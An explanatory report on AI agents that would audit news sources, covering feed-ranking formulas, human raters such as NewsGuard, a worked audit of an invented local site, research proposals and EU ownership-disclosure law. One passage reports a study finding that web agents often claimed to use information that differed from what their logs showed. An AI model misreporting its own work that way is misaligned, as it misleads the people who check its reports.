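# AI agents that audit news and information sources

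## How feeds choose what people see, and how sources were judged before AI

A source-auditing agent is an AI system that finds and weighs evidence about an information source, such as a news site, a think tank or a social media account, and reports on how trustworthy the source is. It would examine who owns the source, how accurate its past claims have been and how it tries to persuade people. The proposal is that people with access to these reports would depend less on social media feeds, which mostly rank posts by how likely each user is to react to them.

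Historians and journalists have long judged sources by hand, and since the 2010s a few organisations have done so for news websites as a regular service. An AI system might do the same work faster and for far more sources. The effect on readers would depend partly on how feeds now choose what people see.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

Engagement-optimised recommendation means ranking items by how likely a user is to click, watch, reply or share. X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually well documented case, because the company has published large parts of its code. When a user opens the "For You" page there, software first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 and put the number of candidates at about 1,700. A machine-learning model then estimates,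 for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. Every action has a weight, a number that expresses how much the platform values it. The software multiplies each probability by the weight of its action and adds up the results:

score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

Apart from some later adjustments, the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

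Suppose a platform's sum counts only clicks, replies and shares, and the platform has to rank two items for the same reader.

| Action | Weight | Probability for a careful report | Probability for an inflammatory post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The report scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25, and the post scores 0.08 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.63. The reader is more likely to open the report, but the post ranks first because this platform gives replies and shares much more weight than clicks. With these probabilities, the report would rank first only if the weight on a click were greater than the weight on a share plus twice the weight on a reply, a total of 20 here.

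The ranking therefore depends on a prediction of what the reader will do and on the weight given to each action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, stress that the platform sets these weights by its own judgement and can easily change them. In 2023 Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so one predicted reply counted for as much as 27 predicted likes. The weights that X published in August 2026 lowered the reply to 5. Whatever the weights, the score is a sum, so a post that few people would reply to can still rank high if enough people would like it.

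Some weights are negative. The 15 actions that X (2026) lists for its current model include blocking or muting the author and reporting the post, and a high chance of any of these lowers a post's ranking. In the invented example, a 1% chance that the reader reports the inflammatory post, at a weight of −40, would take 0.40 off its score, leaving it at 0.23, just below the careful report. But these actions reflect the reader's displeasure, and a reader can just as easily report an accurate article because it is unwelcome.

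Most major platforms use some version of this scheme, according to the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* He noted that no major platform had published its formula before Twitter did in 2023. Platforms rely on clicks and replies because they can measure them immediately for every post. A company may want contented users who come back for years, or even a well-informed public, but it has no good way to measure how showing one post at one moment contributes to either. Narayanan explains this in the institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, which also describes how a poorly chosen measure can backfire. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, which led to a flood of misleading thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time.

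The software predicts whether someone will respond to a post mainly from behaviour. It looks at how similar people responded to similar posts, and it judges how similar people are largely by what they have responded to before. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists signals as specific as how often a user engaged with sports content in the past 30 days. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even so, most individual predictions are wrong. In 2023 users engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok, so the probabilities in the invented example are higher than is typical. The method works because small differences add up over millions of users.

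The formula has no term for who published an item or whether it is true, but facts about the author can still affect the score indirectly. Bekavac and Mayer found that the prediction model in X's 2025 code receives the author's verification status and a reputation score that X computes from who follows whom. Both can change the predicted probabilities, though the released code does not show by how much. Neither has much to do with accuracy, because anyone can buy the blue verification badge with a subscription, and the reputation score is higher for accounts whose followers have many followers themselves. X's 2023 code directly multiplied the scores of paying authors by two or four.

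Platforms also adjust the weighted sum. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on algorithmic filtering, calls this sum the core ranking and distinguishes it from the full ranking, which usually adds estimates such as whether an item is clickbait or low-quality news. These adjustments can have large effects. In a simplified simulation by Narayanan, making users 10% less likely to see a post hardly changed how far it spread, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold. Outsiders seldom learn what the labels behind these adjustments mean. X's 2025 code has places for labels such as "spam" that the company's AI model, Grok, attaches to posts, but Bekavac and Mayer could find no definition of them in the release. It is therefore hard to tell how much feeds already check sources. X's feed does appear to treat outrage as a sign of interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm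 Disagrees With You* (2026), and to demote traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia (2026).

### Source criticism

Source criticism is the practice, among historians and journalists, of asking who produced a document, why, and with what track record. A historian who finds a letter about a battle asks whether the writer was there, how long after the battle they wrote it, whom they hoped to please, and whether anyone on the other side tells the same story. A reporter with a leaked file asks the same kinds of questions, but more quickly.

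The answers affect how much independent support a sensible reader will want before believing a claim. They do not settle whether the claim is true, because a source can publish accurate or inaccurate figures whether or not it has a stake in the matter.

In 2019, The Christian Science Monitor's *Can old-fashioned journalism combat fake news?* described a website called what-is-fracking.com, which came up near the top of a Google search for "What is fracking?" Visitors to the calm, well-designed site read that hydraulic fracturing does not contaminate drinking water and helps to raise local wages. The American Petroleum Institute, the trade association of the US oil and gas industry, owned and ran the site. The only hint of this was a copyright notice in small type at the foot of each page, with a link to "api.org". A visitor could have read every article closely without finding a reason for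 suspicion, because the important fact was who published the site, and the quickest way to find that out was to look outside it.

Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, told The Christian Science Monitor that people tend not to check a source against what they already know because it takes a lot of mental effort. Still, research by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook found that non-experts across the political spectrum tended to trust mainstream outlets more than low-quality or hyperpartisan ones. They were worse at telling a good mainstream outlet from a mediocre one, which is where a more careful check would help them most.

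### The expert raters

Some organisations do this checking for readers, using staff or volunteers to rate outlets by published criteria. This report calls these organisations expert raters. Two of them appear throughout the research on AI and news sources.

NewsGuard, a US company founded by the journalist Steven Brill and the former Wall Street Journal publisher Gordon Crovitz, has rated news sites since 2018. Its paid journalists examine each site against nine criteria and contact its owners for comment. The criterion NewsGuard calls most important is whether a site "repeatedly publishes false or egregiously misleading news". Others are fairly easy for an outsider to check, such as whether the site labels its advertising or gives biographies or contact details for its writers. "Gathers and presents information responsibly" leaves more to the rater's judgement. Each site receives a score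 out of 100, and NewsGuard admits only sources that score at least 60 to its own chatbot. Each site also receives a written "Nutrition Label", which covers its ownership, history, advertising policy and editorial stance and can run to more than a thousand words.

The score is a reliability rating, a score or label that sums up how much a source deserves trust. The written account is close to what researchers call a media background check, a short description of an outlet's ownership, funding, history, leanings and failed fact-checks. Readers who see only the score have to trust the rater, while the written account gives them details they can dispute.

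Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller website, grades outlets separately for political leaning and for how factual their reporting is. The separate grades matter because readers can't tell from an outlet's politics alone how careful it is with facts.

This work is slow because someone has to read a fair sample of each site's articles, find out who pays for it, look for corrections, write to the owners and then give reasons that will stand up to a complaint. When NewsGuard described its method to technology companies, Brill told The Christian Science Monitor, "they were horrified at how inefficient it is". Brill disagreed, with some justification, since the 2,200 sites the company had covered by early 2019 carried, by its own count, more than 96% of the online news that Americans saw and shared. The sites outside that group are harder to cover. NewsGuard's inventory has since grown to more than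 12,000 sites, but a single Russian influence operation published 6.3 million articles in 2025, according to NewsGuard. New sites are cheap to set up, and readers most need help with sites they don't know.

Raters cope with the volume by judging whole outlets, which saves a lot of work but gives a good outlet's worst article the same mark as its best. Brill conceded that if NewsGuard had existed before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it would not have put a red mark on The New York Times's reporting about weapons of mass destruction, which the paper later judged not critical enough of official claims. The written labels have gaps too. In 2019 the Times's label covered a 2003 scandal over the reporter Jayson Blair and some discredited reporting from 1931, but left out the Iraq coverage. Brill said it should be there and would be added. Someone has to notice and fix such omissions for thousands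 of outlets. Not everyone accepts that a private company should rate outlets at all, and one critic likened the practice to censorship.

### From statistical prediction to agents

Attempts to automate the raters' work began before today's chatbots. In 2018 Ramy Baly of MIT and colleagues there and in Qatar and Bulgaria trained a system on 1,066 websites that Media Bias/Fact Check had graded, using each site's articles, Wikipedia page, Twitter account and web address. The system predicted a site's factuality with about 65% accuracy and its political bias with about 70%, according to Popular Science's *This AI can help spot biased websites and false news*. It learned which features tend to go with a poor grade, such as emotional language or the lack of a Wikipedia page, but did not investigate anything. An honest new site without a Wikipedia page would therefore start at a disadvantage.

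Current proposals rely on language models. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next words in a text by training on a very large amount of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. It can summarise an article or compare it with another, but its stored knowledge of any particular outlet is less dependable, because that knowledge stops at the date training ended and is thin on subjects few people have written about. If a user asks who owns a small local news site, a model without access to documents may name a former owner or invent a plausible name.

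The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database using the user's question, then gives the model both the question and text from the results. The model can then draw on a company filing from last week, and the user can open the same filing to check the answer. However, much of the problem then lies in which documents are chosen. If the search returns what-is-fracking.com, the model may repeat the American Petroleum Institute's case in its own neutral tone.

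Human raters can decide in advance which documents a chatbot may use. NewsGuard's chatbot, NewsGuard AI, answers only from sites that NewsGuard's journalists consider generally reliable. It also draws on a catalogue of 64,000 examples of false claims, so it can cite a rebuttal when one of those claims comes up. This approach is of little help with sites that NewsGuard has not yet reviewed.

An agent is a language model that can take actions and use the results to choose the next one. The model requests a search or a particular page, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the results to the model's input. The model then makes another request or writes its answer. With what-is-fracking.com, an agent could follow the copyright link to api.org, find out what the institute is and who its members are, and look for studies of drinking water by people the industry does not pay. A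 system like Baly's could use only the features its designers chose beforehand. An agent can follow a lead that nobody anticipated, but it can also misread the copyright notice and spend the rest of its search investigating the wrong organisation.

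## What a source-auditing agent is and what it would do

A source-auditing agent has to search for evidence before it reports on a source. This rules out statistical predictors such as Baly's 2018 system and chatbots that answer "Is this site reliable?" from memory.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "epistemic AI agent" for a system that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and whose actions shape the information around it. A popular source auditor would fit that description. Its mistakes would matter more than a private research assistant's, because a wrong report about a newspaper would reach that newspaper's readers and advertisers.

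### Claims, files and removals

*MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) describes automated fact-checking as finding claims worth checking, retrieving evidence and deciding whether each claim is true. Given the sentence "The council spent £4 million on the library", a fact-checker would look for the council's accounts. A source auditor would check who published the sentence and how often that publisher's earlier figures were right.

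An auditor needs fact-checks to build up a track record, and a fact-checker needs an auditor to judge which evidence to believe. Automated fact-checkers often take their evidence at face value, as Nichols and colleagues point out. The process can become circular, because an auditor that checks one news site against another must also assess the second site. In practice the checking has to stop somewhere, usually at documents such as court records or company accounts.

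Content authentication shows where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, writes technical standards that let the maker of a photograph attach a verifiable record of how they created and edited it. Under its principles, the standards should only provide a way to check whether the record belongs to the file and is free from tampering, not whether the record is "good" or "bad". A dishonest site can therefore publish a genuine photograph that has a valid record and a false caption.

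A moderation filter removes items or makes them harder to find, while an auditor only reports. This difference can disappear once a platform acts on the reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) counts removal, demotion and loss of advertising income as content moderation when a platform uses them against illegal content or breaches of its terms. A platform would therefore be moderating if its terms banned unreliable sources and it demoted every site with a poor audit.

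### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a reader asks about the Calder Ferry Courier, a news site in an invented English town. The town is divided over a planned warehouse park, which the Courier covers every week.

The agent starts by identifying the publisher. The site's "About" page describes the site as independent local journalism but names nobody. The privacy policy mentions a company, Ferry Media Ltd, and the agent matches its address to an entry in the national company register. If the agent picks the wrong Ferry Media, all its later findings will be about a different company.

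The agent then looks for the outlet's owners and funding. Nichols and colleagues did this with a fixed set of searches, each combining an outlet's exact name with the word "news" and a topic such as "funding", "ownership" or "bias". A small model picked out passages that answered questions like "How is this outlet funded?", and a larger one revised its draft after reading each passage. An agent could begin the same way and then follow up on what it finds. In this case, the register shows that Ferry Media's only director also runs a public relations firm, and the firm's website lists the warehouse developer as a client. This is a good reason to look closely at the Courier's warehouse coverage, but it does not show that the developer pays for articles, and the agent should make that clear in its report.

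Searches for a small local site often return very little, and a model may fill the gap with an assumption. An agent that finds nothing should report that instead. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples from a Llama model. The model rated one obscure site low because it could find no information about it, and this matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating only by luck. It gave witneygazette.com a medium rating because "it appears to be a local news website", although Media Bias/Fact Check rates that site highly.

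Next the agent randomly samples 60 past articles from the Courier's general coverage and 20 from its coverage of the warehouse park. Random sampling is harder than taking the top search engine results, but it avoids favouring the articles that attracted the most attention. From each article the agent extracts statements that it can check against council minutes, planning applications and similar documents.

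| Sample | Claims checked | Correct | Wrong | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General coverage | 118 | 112 | 4 | 2 |
| Warehouse park | 40 | 31 | 9 | 0 |

All nine errors about the warehouse park favour the developer. One article puts the number of jobs at 1,200, but the planning application lists 450. About 8% of the Courier's claims across both samples are wrong, with a rate of about 3% in its general coverage and more than 22% on the warehouse park. A resident deciding whether to object to the plan needs the warehouse park rate.

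The agent also examines framing, meaning the choice of words, quotations and emphasis. It finds that the Courier calls supporters of the plan "residents" and opponents "activists", and that it quotes the developer in 18 of the 20 articles and an opponent in three.

The written report would resemble a media background check. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) introduced the task of generating these checks automatically. Media Bias/Fact Check's entry on the Canadian outlet Rebel News is a good human-written example. It covers the outlet's founders, its owner and its income from advertising, subscriptions and donations. It also quotes headlines with loaded wording and lists failed fact-checks, including a false story that Bill Gates was calling for compulsory vaccination. The Courier's report would give the same kind of detail, with a link for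 every factual statement.

Links alone do not prove that the agent used the linked pages. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested agents on 750 tasks in which the first page suggested the wrong answer and the decisive fact was on a secondary page. Accuracy dropped sharply when the agents had to overturn a plausible first impression, and the information they claimed to have used often differed from what their logs showed. An audit should therefore include a log of the agent's searches and the pages it opened. Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two agents disagree, a third could examine both logs.

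Finally, the agent revises the report when the evidence changes. If the Courier's director reports selling the public relations firm in March, the agent checks the register, corrects the paragraph and keeps the old version with its date. Researchers' prototypes are not built for this. Nichols and colleagues told their model not to delete existing points during an update, to avoid losing information. A live service with that rule would keep listing former owners as current ones.

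### Forethought's sketches

The most detailed proposal for tools of this kind is *Design Sketches*, published on 25 December 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. It describes five possible tools, of which reliability tracking and provenance tracing come closest to source auditing. The other three would add context to misleading web pages, highlight manipulative rhetoric, and test AI systems for bias and flattery. Forethought calls them all early sketches and expects that the technologies people eventually build could look quite different.

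Reliability tracking uses software to assemble a track record. The software collects a person's or organisation's public statements, picks out specific claims with their dates, and sorts the claims by the kind of test they need.

| Type | Invented example | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual claim | "Crime in the town fell last year" | Does it agree with the primary source? |
| Prediction | "The factory will close by June" | Did it happen? |
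| Promise | "We will reopen the bridge in 2027" | Did they do it on time? |

A language model scores each claim, and the software combines the scores into a separate rating for each type of claim. The software can also look for patterns by topic and show readers, for example, that a chief executive is accurate about sales but always overpromises on delivery dates. Readers can open the individual scores and change how the software calculates the ratings.

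Many statements are too vague for a simple test. If a minister promises to fix the bridge "soon", Forethought proposes that the agent score each plausible meaning and take a weighted average. On controversial subjects, the agent would let users choose which sources to trust, or mark the claim as disputed. People could game the system by deleting old mistakes or by making only safe claims, such as that markets will "go up or down". To counter this, the agent would track who deletes statements and who makes interesting claims, although "interesting" is a matter of judgement.

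Provenance tracing follows a claim back to the evidence behind it. Suppose the Courier reports that a third of local shops will close without the warehouse park. The software splits the article into single claims and follows the citations for this one to a business magazine, then to a press release, and finally to a developer-funded survey of 90 shopkeepers. Ten websites may carry the figure, but all of them rely on that survey. The software scores the reliability of each link in the chain, allowing for conflicts of interest and for sources that cite one another in a circle.

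Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to source-auditing agents, apart from cost at very large scale and the way errors accumulate when a model works from its own earlier output. According to figures in *GauntletScore* (2026), in October 2026 the newest models from four leading companies added unsupported claims to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries of a document they had been given. If each of five steps in a chain carried an independent risk of that size, the chance of at least one error would be between 29% and 66%. Tracing software can quote the original wording instead of summarising at every step, so these figures illustrate the risk rather than predict how often it would make errors.

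*A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, also from December 2025, makes a related proposal for a "full epistemic stack". Goldhaber and Sourbut wrote it in a personal capacity, though both work at the Future of Life Foundation. The bottom layer of the stack records observations, data and who produced them. Above it, a map shows which claims rest on which evidence and how critics have responded. Judgements of trust come last, in whatever application the reader uses, so a Catholic newspaper and a secular one could draw on the same map and still weigh the sources differently. Goldhaber and Sourbut expect that most people will rarely consult the stack themselves, but that their AI assistants will. Sourbut and Jacobson have since announced, in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, that the foundation has set aside about $200,000 in prizes for ways of building reliable knowledge bases with AI.

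### What an audit costs

Forethought estimates that assessing one person's track record would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars. The range is wide because an assessment might require checking hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, and for each claim a model might use thousands of tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge.

Checking 2,000 claims at 5,000 tokens each would use 10 million tokens. This would cost about $30 at $3 per million tokens, the input price *VEX-Bench* (2026) used to calculate the cost of AI fact-checking. Forethought does not mention search fees in its estimate, but they made up about two-thirds of the cost in *VEX-Bench*. At the 2.5 cents per search that *VEX-Bench* assumed, one search per claim would add $50, for a total of $80.

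Few people would pay $80 to audit a website they might visit once, but if 10,000 readers share the audit, it costs each of them less than a cent. The saving is smaller for local sites, which have fewer readers but need about as many claims checked for the same level of confidence. Split among 400 readers, an audit of the Courier would cost 20 cents each, and the same again for every full update. A mistake in a shared audit also misleads everyone who relies on it. Readers who disagree about which sources to trust could still share the collecting and checking, which is the expensive part, and then apply their own weights to the results.

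Spending more on an audit does not reliably improve it. *HALLMARK*, a 2026 test of AI systems that check citations, found that letting a model use tools multiplied the cost by two to five without a proportional gain. Earlier studies reviewed in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that a web-search agent gave better verdicts on political claims but not on claims from Wikipedia, and that forcing a model to search more raised costs without improving accuracy. A sensible agent would do a cheap first pass and spend more only where the evidence conflicts.

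### What readers would see, and where

The same audit could reach people in several forms.

| Output | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written report | Readers can follow the links and dispute the details | It takes minutes to read |
| Score | Readers can compare sources at a glance | It hides the reasons |
| Warning label | Readers see it before they open an article | It needs a cut-off, which treats near-identical sources differently |
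| Input to a ranking system | It works without any effort from readers | Readers may not know that it exists |

A long explanation isn't always better for the reader. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people either ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more just because it offered one. They favour displays that let people open the evidence if they want it, such as a short summary with the full report underneath.

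Scores work best for sources that are clearly good or clearly bad. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) built an artificial internet to test AI agents and left out websites of medium credibility because, in pilot runs, the models had struggled to tell them from good and bad ones. Readers meet many such sites. A score of 55 could mean a dull but honest newspaper with poor labelling or, as with the Courier, a decent one with a single serious conflict of interest.

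A small error in a reliability rating can change the order of a ranked feed. In the invented feed described earlier, the careful report scored 0.25 and the inflammatory post 0.63. Suppose the platform multiplied each score by a reliability rating between 0 and 1. With ratings of 0.9 and 0.3, the report would come first, by 0.225 to 0.189. If the auditor rated the post's author 0.4 instead of 0.3, the post would score 0.252 and return to the top.

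Who hosts the audits also matters. A browser extension could show them on any website without the website's permission, but people would have to install it. In a discussion under *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026), one reader objected that extensions are almost never widely adopted, then looked up ad blockers and was surprised to find that about 30% of internet users have one. An audit extension may attract fewer users, since it adds something to read instead of making pages quicker to read as an ad blocker does.

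A social media platform could show audits to everyone by default. X does something similar with Community Notes, corrections that appear under a post if users across the political spectrum find them helpful. But a platform that earns money from engagement has an incentive to be lenient with sources that generate a lot of it. A publisher that rates its own content has a more obvious conflict of interest. When Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the Los Angeles Times, announced AI-generated ratings of the paper's content, Techdirt objected that the tool would reflect his biases.

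Another reader in the same discussion suggested building the tools into AI assistants. A chatbot with web search already chooses sources for its users and could audit them before it answers, but the user would then depend on one company for both the answer and the judgement of its sources. An independent service such as NewsGuard avoids this problem but has to find its own funding and audience. It may be most practical for independent services to do the audits and for platforms and chatbots to display them. Forethought compares this to weather satellites, which improve forecasts even for people who never look at satellite data.

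### From cheap checking to honest sources

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in how sources behave rather than from better-informed readers. It describes two equilibria, or states that tend to sustain themselves. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public information is honest, people frown on exceptions, and investigating a suspected lie is often worth someone's time. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that it carries little penalty, so people keep lying. Forethought compares this to corruption, which also persists where everybody expects it.

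The reasoning comes down to a simple sum. Dishonesty pays when

gain from misleading people > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a misleading story earns a site $1,000 and has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the site $5,000. The expected penalty is only $250. If cheap auditing raised the chance of exposure to 40%, the expected penalty would be $2,000, and honesty would pay better. A whole society would change in this way only if several conditions were met.

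Automated checking has to be cheap. It is cheaper than human work, since Nichols and colleagues cite an estimate that one claim can take a journalist a full day, but it still costs much more than producing falsehoods. In *VEX-Bench*, an article from the cheapest models cost about 0.1 cents to generate and more than 20 cents to check. At those rates, the 6.3 million articles that NewsGuard attributed to one Russian operation in 2025 would cost about $6,300 to write and more than $1.26 million to check. This gap is a strong argument for auditing sources instead of individual articles, although the operators can keep opening new sites.

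The audits have to be accurate enough to separate honest sources from dishonest ones. Forethought expects errors but thinks developers could very likely make them small enough for the results to be meaningful.

People also have to see the results. Forethought admits that these tools are most valuable if they reach a lot of people, yet most people will not seek them out. In the example above, if only one reader in 20 saw the audit, exposure might cost the site $250 instead of $5,000, which would not deter it even if exposure were certain. But not every reader has to care, because a few large advertisers, or the AI assistants that Goldhaber and Sourbut have in mind, could impose much of the cost. Goldhaber and Sourbut also mention many earlier projects of this kind that achieved very little, and they think distribution was probably the biggest difficulty.

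People also have to trust the right auditor. Unreliable sources have a reason to call the ratings unreliable, and Forethought expects that some may set up rival tools. It thinks a method that outsiders can inspect is probably essential. When a reader worried that models might be subtly biased, the reply on Forethought's newsletter was that "we'll partly find out as we go". Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) gives a stronger warning about "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre or slanted tool wins people's confidence early and keeps it by recommending itself. It treats misinformation tracking as the central case. Forethought's earlier essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) describes a similar trap for whole societies, since people who are poor at judging evidence will also be poor at judging which methods would help them. It suggests having many institutions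 with different political affiliations verify such systems, so that most people can find one they trust.

Finally, sources have to respond by becoming more accurate rather than attacking the auditor. Some will sue. Forethought thinks it would help to publish the method in full and state that a rating is only the output of that method. This may protect a score better than it protects a factual claim such as "the developer's publicist owns this newspaper", which does real damage if it is false. A small charity might withdraw even an accurate audit because it could not afford to defend it in court, and the sources most willing to sue would then have the cleanest records.

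## Compiling a background check on ownership, funding and history

A careful background check distinguishes who legally owns the outlet, who ultimately controls it, who pays for it, and whether its editors can publish what they choose. For example, an agent could get the claim "the developer's publicist owns this newspaper" wrong in several ways. The publicist might hold the shares for somebody else, own only a few of them, or own them all and leave the editor alone.

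### Four meanings of "who is behind it"

An outlet's legal owner is the person, company or trust that holds its shares. The person who ultimately controls the outlet, whom lawyers call the beneficial owner, may do so through a chain of several companies. Suppose an investor called Hale owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a newspaper. Hale's financial stake in the newspaper is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, but Hale can outvote the other shareholders at both levels and so controls the paper. An agent that copied the first name in the register would report the holding company, and one that reported only the 36% would make Hale look like a minority investor.

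Control can also change without a sale. In November 2026 a Turkish court appointed a state-run fund as trustee over a company linked to the owner of Sözcü, a Turkish news organisation. Komarova (2026), writing in *Türkiye* for a coalition of press freedom groups, reported that this put Sözcü TV and its news website under state control. A trustee can run a company without taking over its shares, so the list of shareholders might not change. The channel's past accuracy also became a weaker guide to its future accuracy, because different people were in charge.

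An outlet's funding can come from advertising, subscriptions, donations, grants and the owner's own money. The most important factor is how badly the outlet would suffer if one funder left. A ministry that buys 40% of a newspaper's advertising has power over it even if the state owns no shares.

Editorial independence is the freedom of editors to decide what to publish and how. It is the hardest of the four to document, since an owner can block a story by phone without leaving a public record. An agent has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the rules for dismissing an editor, public resignations, and how the outlet covers its owner's other businesses.

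### Hard cases

A public broadcaster with a protected charter may look like a propaganda channel in a database, because the state set up and funds both. They differ in the rules that protect them and in whether the government follows those rules. The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 law available on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, has a good list of protections to look for. Governments must appoint a public broadcaster's managers through open procedures, using criteria set in advance. They may dismiss managers early only in exceptional cases, with reasons that a court can review. Funding must be adequate and predictable, preferably over several years, so that ministers cannot use annual budget talks to apply pressure. An agent should check the charter for each of these points and then search for recent dismissals and budget cuts, because guarantees of independence can remain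 in a charter long after a government has filled the board with its allies.

*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, a 2024 study by Michael Schlichtkrull of Queen Mary University of London, includes a model-written check of the Syrian Arab News Agency (SANA). The check correctly described SANA as a state-owned, state-funded agency that usually follows the official line. Schlichtkrull saw why this matters in practice when a popular search chatbot denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news. Background checks also need dates. The Syrian government still owns SANA, but since rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, it is a different government with a different line. A state-owned agency can still be useful. SANA is a good source for what the Syrian government has announced, but a poor one for whether the announcement is true.

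European law allows a billionaire who owns a newspaper a good deal of influence over it. The Act recognises that private owners may set an outlet's editorial line and shape its editorial team, and it protects editors' freedom only within that line. An owner who turns a liberal newspaper into a conservative one has therefore not necessarily broken any rule, although readers would want to know. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, reports that an EU-funded ownership database describes Vincent Bolloré's control over French media as worrying, and adds that it is unclear what the EU would do about it. Instead of judging a newspaper by its owner's wealth or politics, an auditor can compare its coverage of the owner's companies with its coverage of their competitors, much as the agent compared the Calder Ferry Courier's warehouse stories with its other articles.

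The agent may never find the owner of an anonymous site. Its report should then list the records it searched and mention the secrecy, as human checkers sometimes do. Of 20 checks by Media Bias/Fact Check that Schlichtkrull examined, 35% mentioned that the outlet failed to disclose something important. Secrecy is weak evidence of dishonesty, though, because a site run by exiled journalists may hide its staff's names to protect their families.

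### Records, and where they run out

Most of the evidence comes from a few kinds of record.

| Record | What it can show | Where it runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company register | Directors, address and often shareholders | The chain may lead to a country with a closed register |
| Company accounts | Income, debts, loans from the owner | Small companies often publish very little |
| The site's own pages | Stated owner, funders and corrections policy | The outlet writes them itself |
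| Domain registration | When somebody registered the web address, and through which firm | The registrant's name is usually hidden |
| Hosting and certificates | Possible links to other sites | Thousands of unrelated sites can share a host |
| Archived web pages | Earlier names, owners and editors | Archives have gaps |

Technical records are most helpful for anonymous sites. Schlichtkrull mentions that Hounsel and colleagues proposed in 2020 using a site's host, domain and security certificate to help predict whether it was trustworthy. A shared host is weak evidence that two sites are connected. A shared advertising account is much stronger evidence, because the money from both sites goes to the same place. Even then, the agent may not know who runs either site.

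Funding is often harder to trace than ownership. A register may list every shareholder of a newspaper but not the supermarket chain that buys half its advertising. An agent can count the advertisements on the newspaper's site, but it can't see the contracts. Many official databases and newspaper archives also charge for access, which further limits automated systems. Nichols and colleagues note that their collection of evidence contains only what is free on the web.

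### What European outlets now have to disclose

In the EU, the law should fill some of these gaps. Article 6 of the European Media Freedom Act requires media companies to make the following easy for their audience to find:

- their legal name and contact details
- direct and indirect owners with enough shares to influence the outlet's operation and strategy, including any state body
- their beneficial owners
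- the total they receive each year from state advertising, and from advertising by public authorities outside the EU

These duties have applied since 8 August 2025, according to *Media service provider reporting obligations* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Each member state must also have a national ownership database. The preamble to the Act goes further and calls for people to have the information as they read, watch or listen, which is close to what a source-auditing agent would offer.

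The law would not have exposed the Courier's conflict of interest, even if Calder Ferry were in the EU. The list covers Ferry Media's owners and advertising by governments, but not the clients of its director's public relations firm or advertising by property developers. A separate paragraph requires news outlets to aim to disclose conflicts of interest, but by whatever measures "they deem appropriate", so an outlet with something to hide can be expected to disclose little.

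Compliance is also uneven. A study published on 12 October 2026 found marked differences in how member states apply the Act, according to the Cyprus News Agency (Pitsilloudis, 2026). The Civil Liberties Union for Europe found in its 2026 report that implementation had stalled in most member states. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *European Overview* (2025) covered a smaller group that included Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary and Spain. Only Finland had fully integrated the Act's standards, according to the International Press Institute, which co-published the research. According to the center's *Media Capture Monitoring Report*, no assessed country fully complied with the provisions on ownership transparency and pluralism.

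Many countries started with little law on ownership disclosure to build on. MediaLaws' *How to interpret the duties of media service providers* (2026) counts only ten member states whose 2025 media laws required ownership disclosure from all media, including newspapers. Even these laws were not enough to prevent opaque ownership, since six of the nine countries where Liberties lists reported cases (Croatia, Germany, Greece, Italy, Slovakia and Slovenia) are among those ten.

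Another difficulty is privacy. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against giving the general public access to registers of beneficial owners, because this could interfere with private life and the protection of personal data. MediaLaws argues that media ownership is different because knowing who controls the news matters to democracy as a whole, and the same view appears in the Act's preamble. But as of May 2026 neither the European Commission nor the board of national regulators had issued guidance on interpreting Article 6. Hungary had also asked the court to annul the entire Act, and that case was still pending in January 2026, when Liberties' *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026) was submitted.

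Some usable databases exist. Ireland has two, which Coimisiún na Meán runs with Dublin City University, and a planned law would oblige outlets to notify the regulator when their details change. The European Media Ownership Monitor covers leading news media in all 27 EU member states and traces each from its ultimate owners to its key decision-makers, according to Nordicom's *New database maps media ownership in the EU* (2026). An agent could use these sources to answer many questions about a national newspaper in seconds, but a list of leading media leaves out small and new sites.

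### Having a model compile the check

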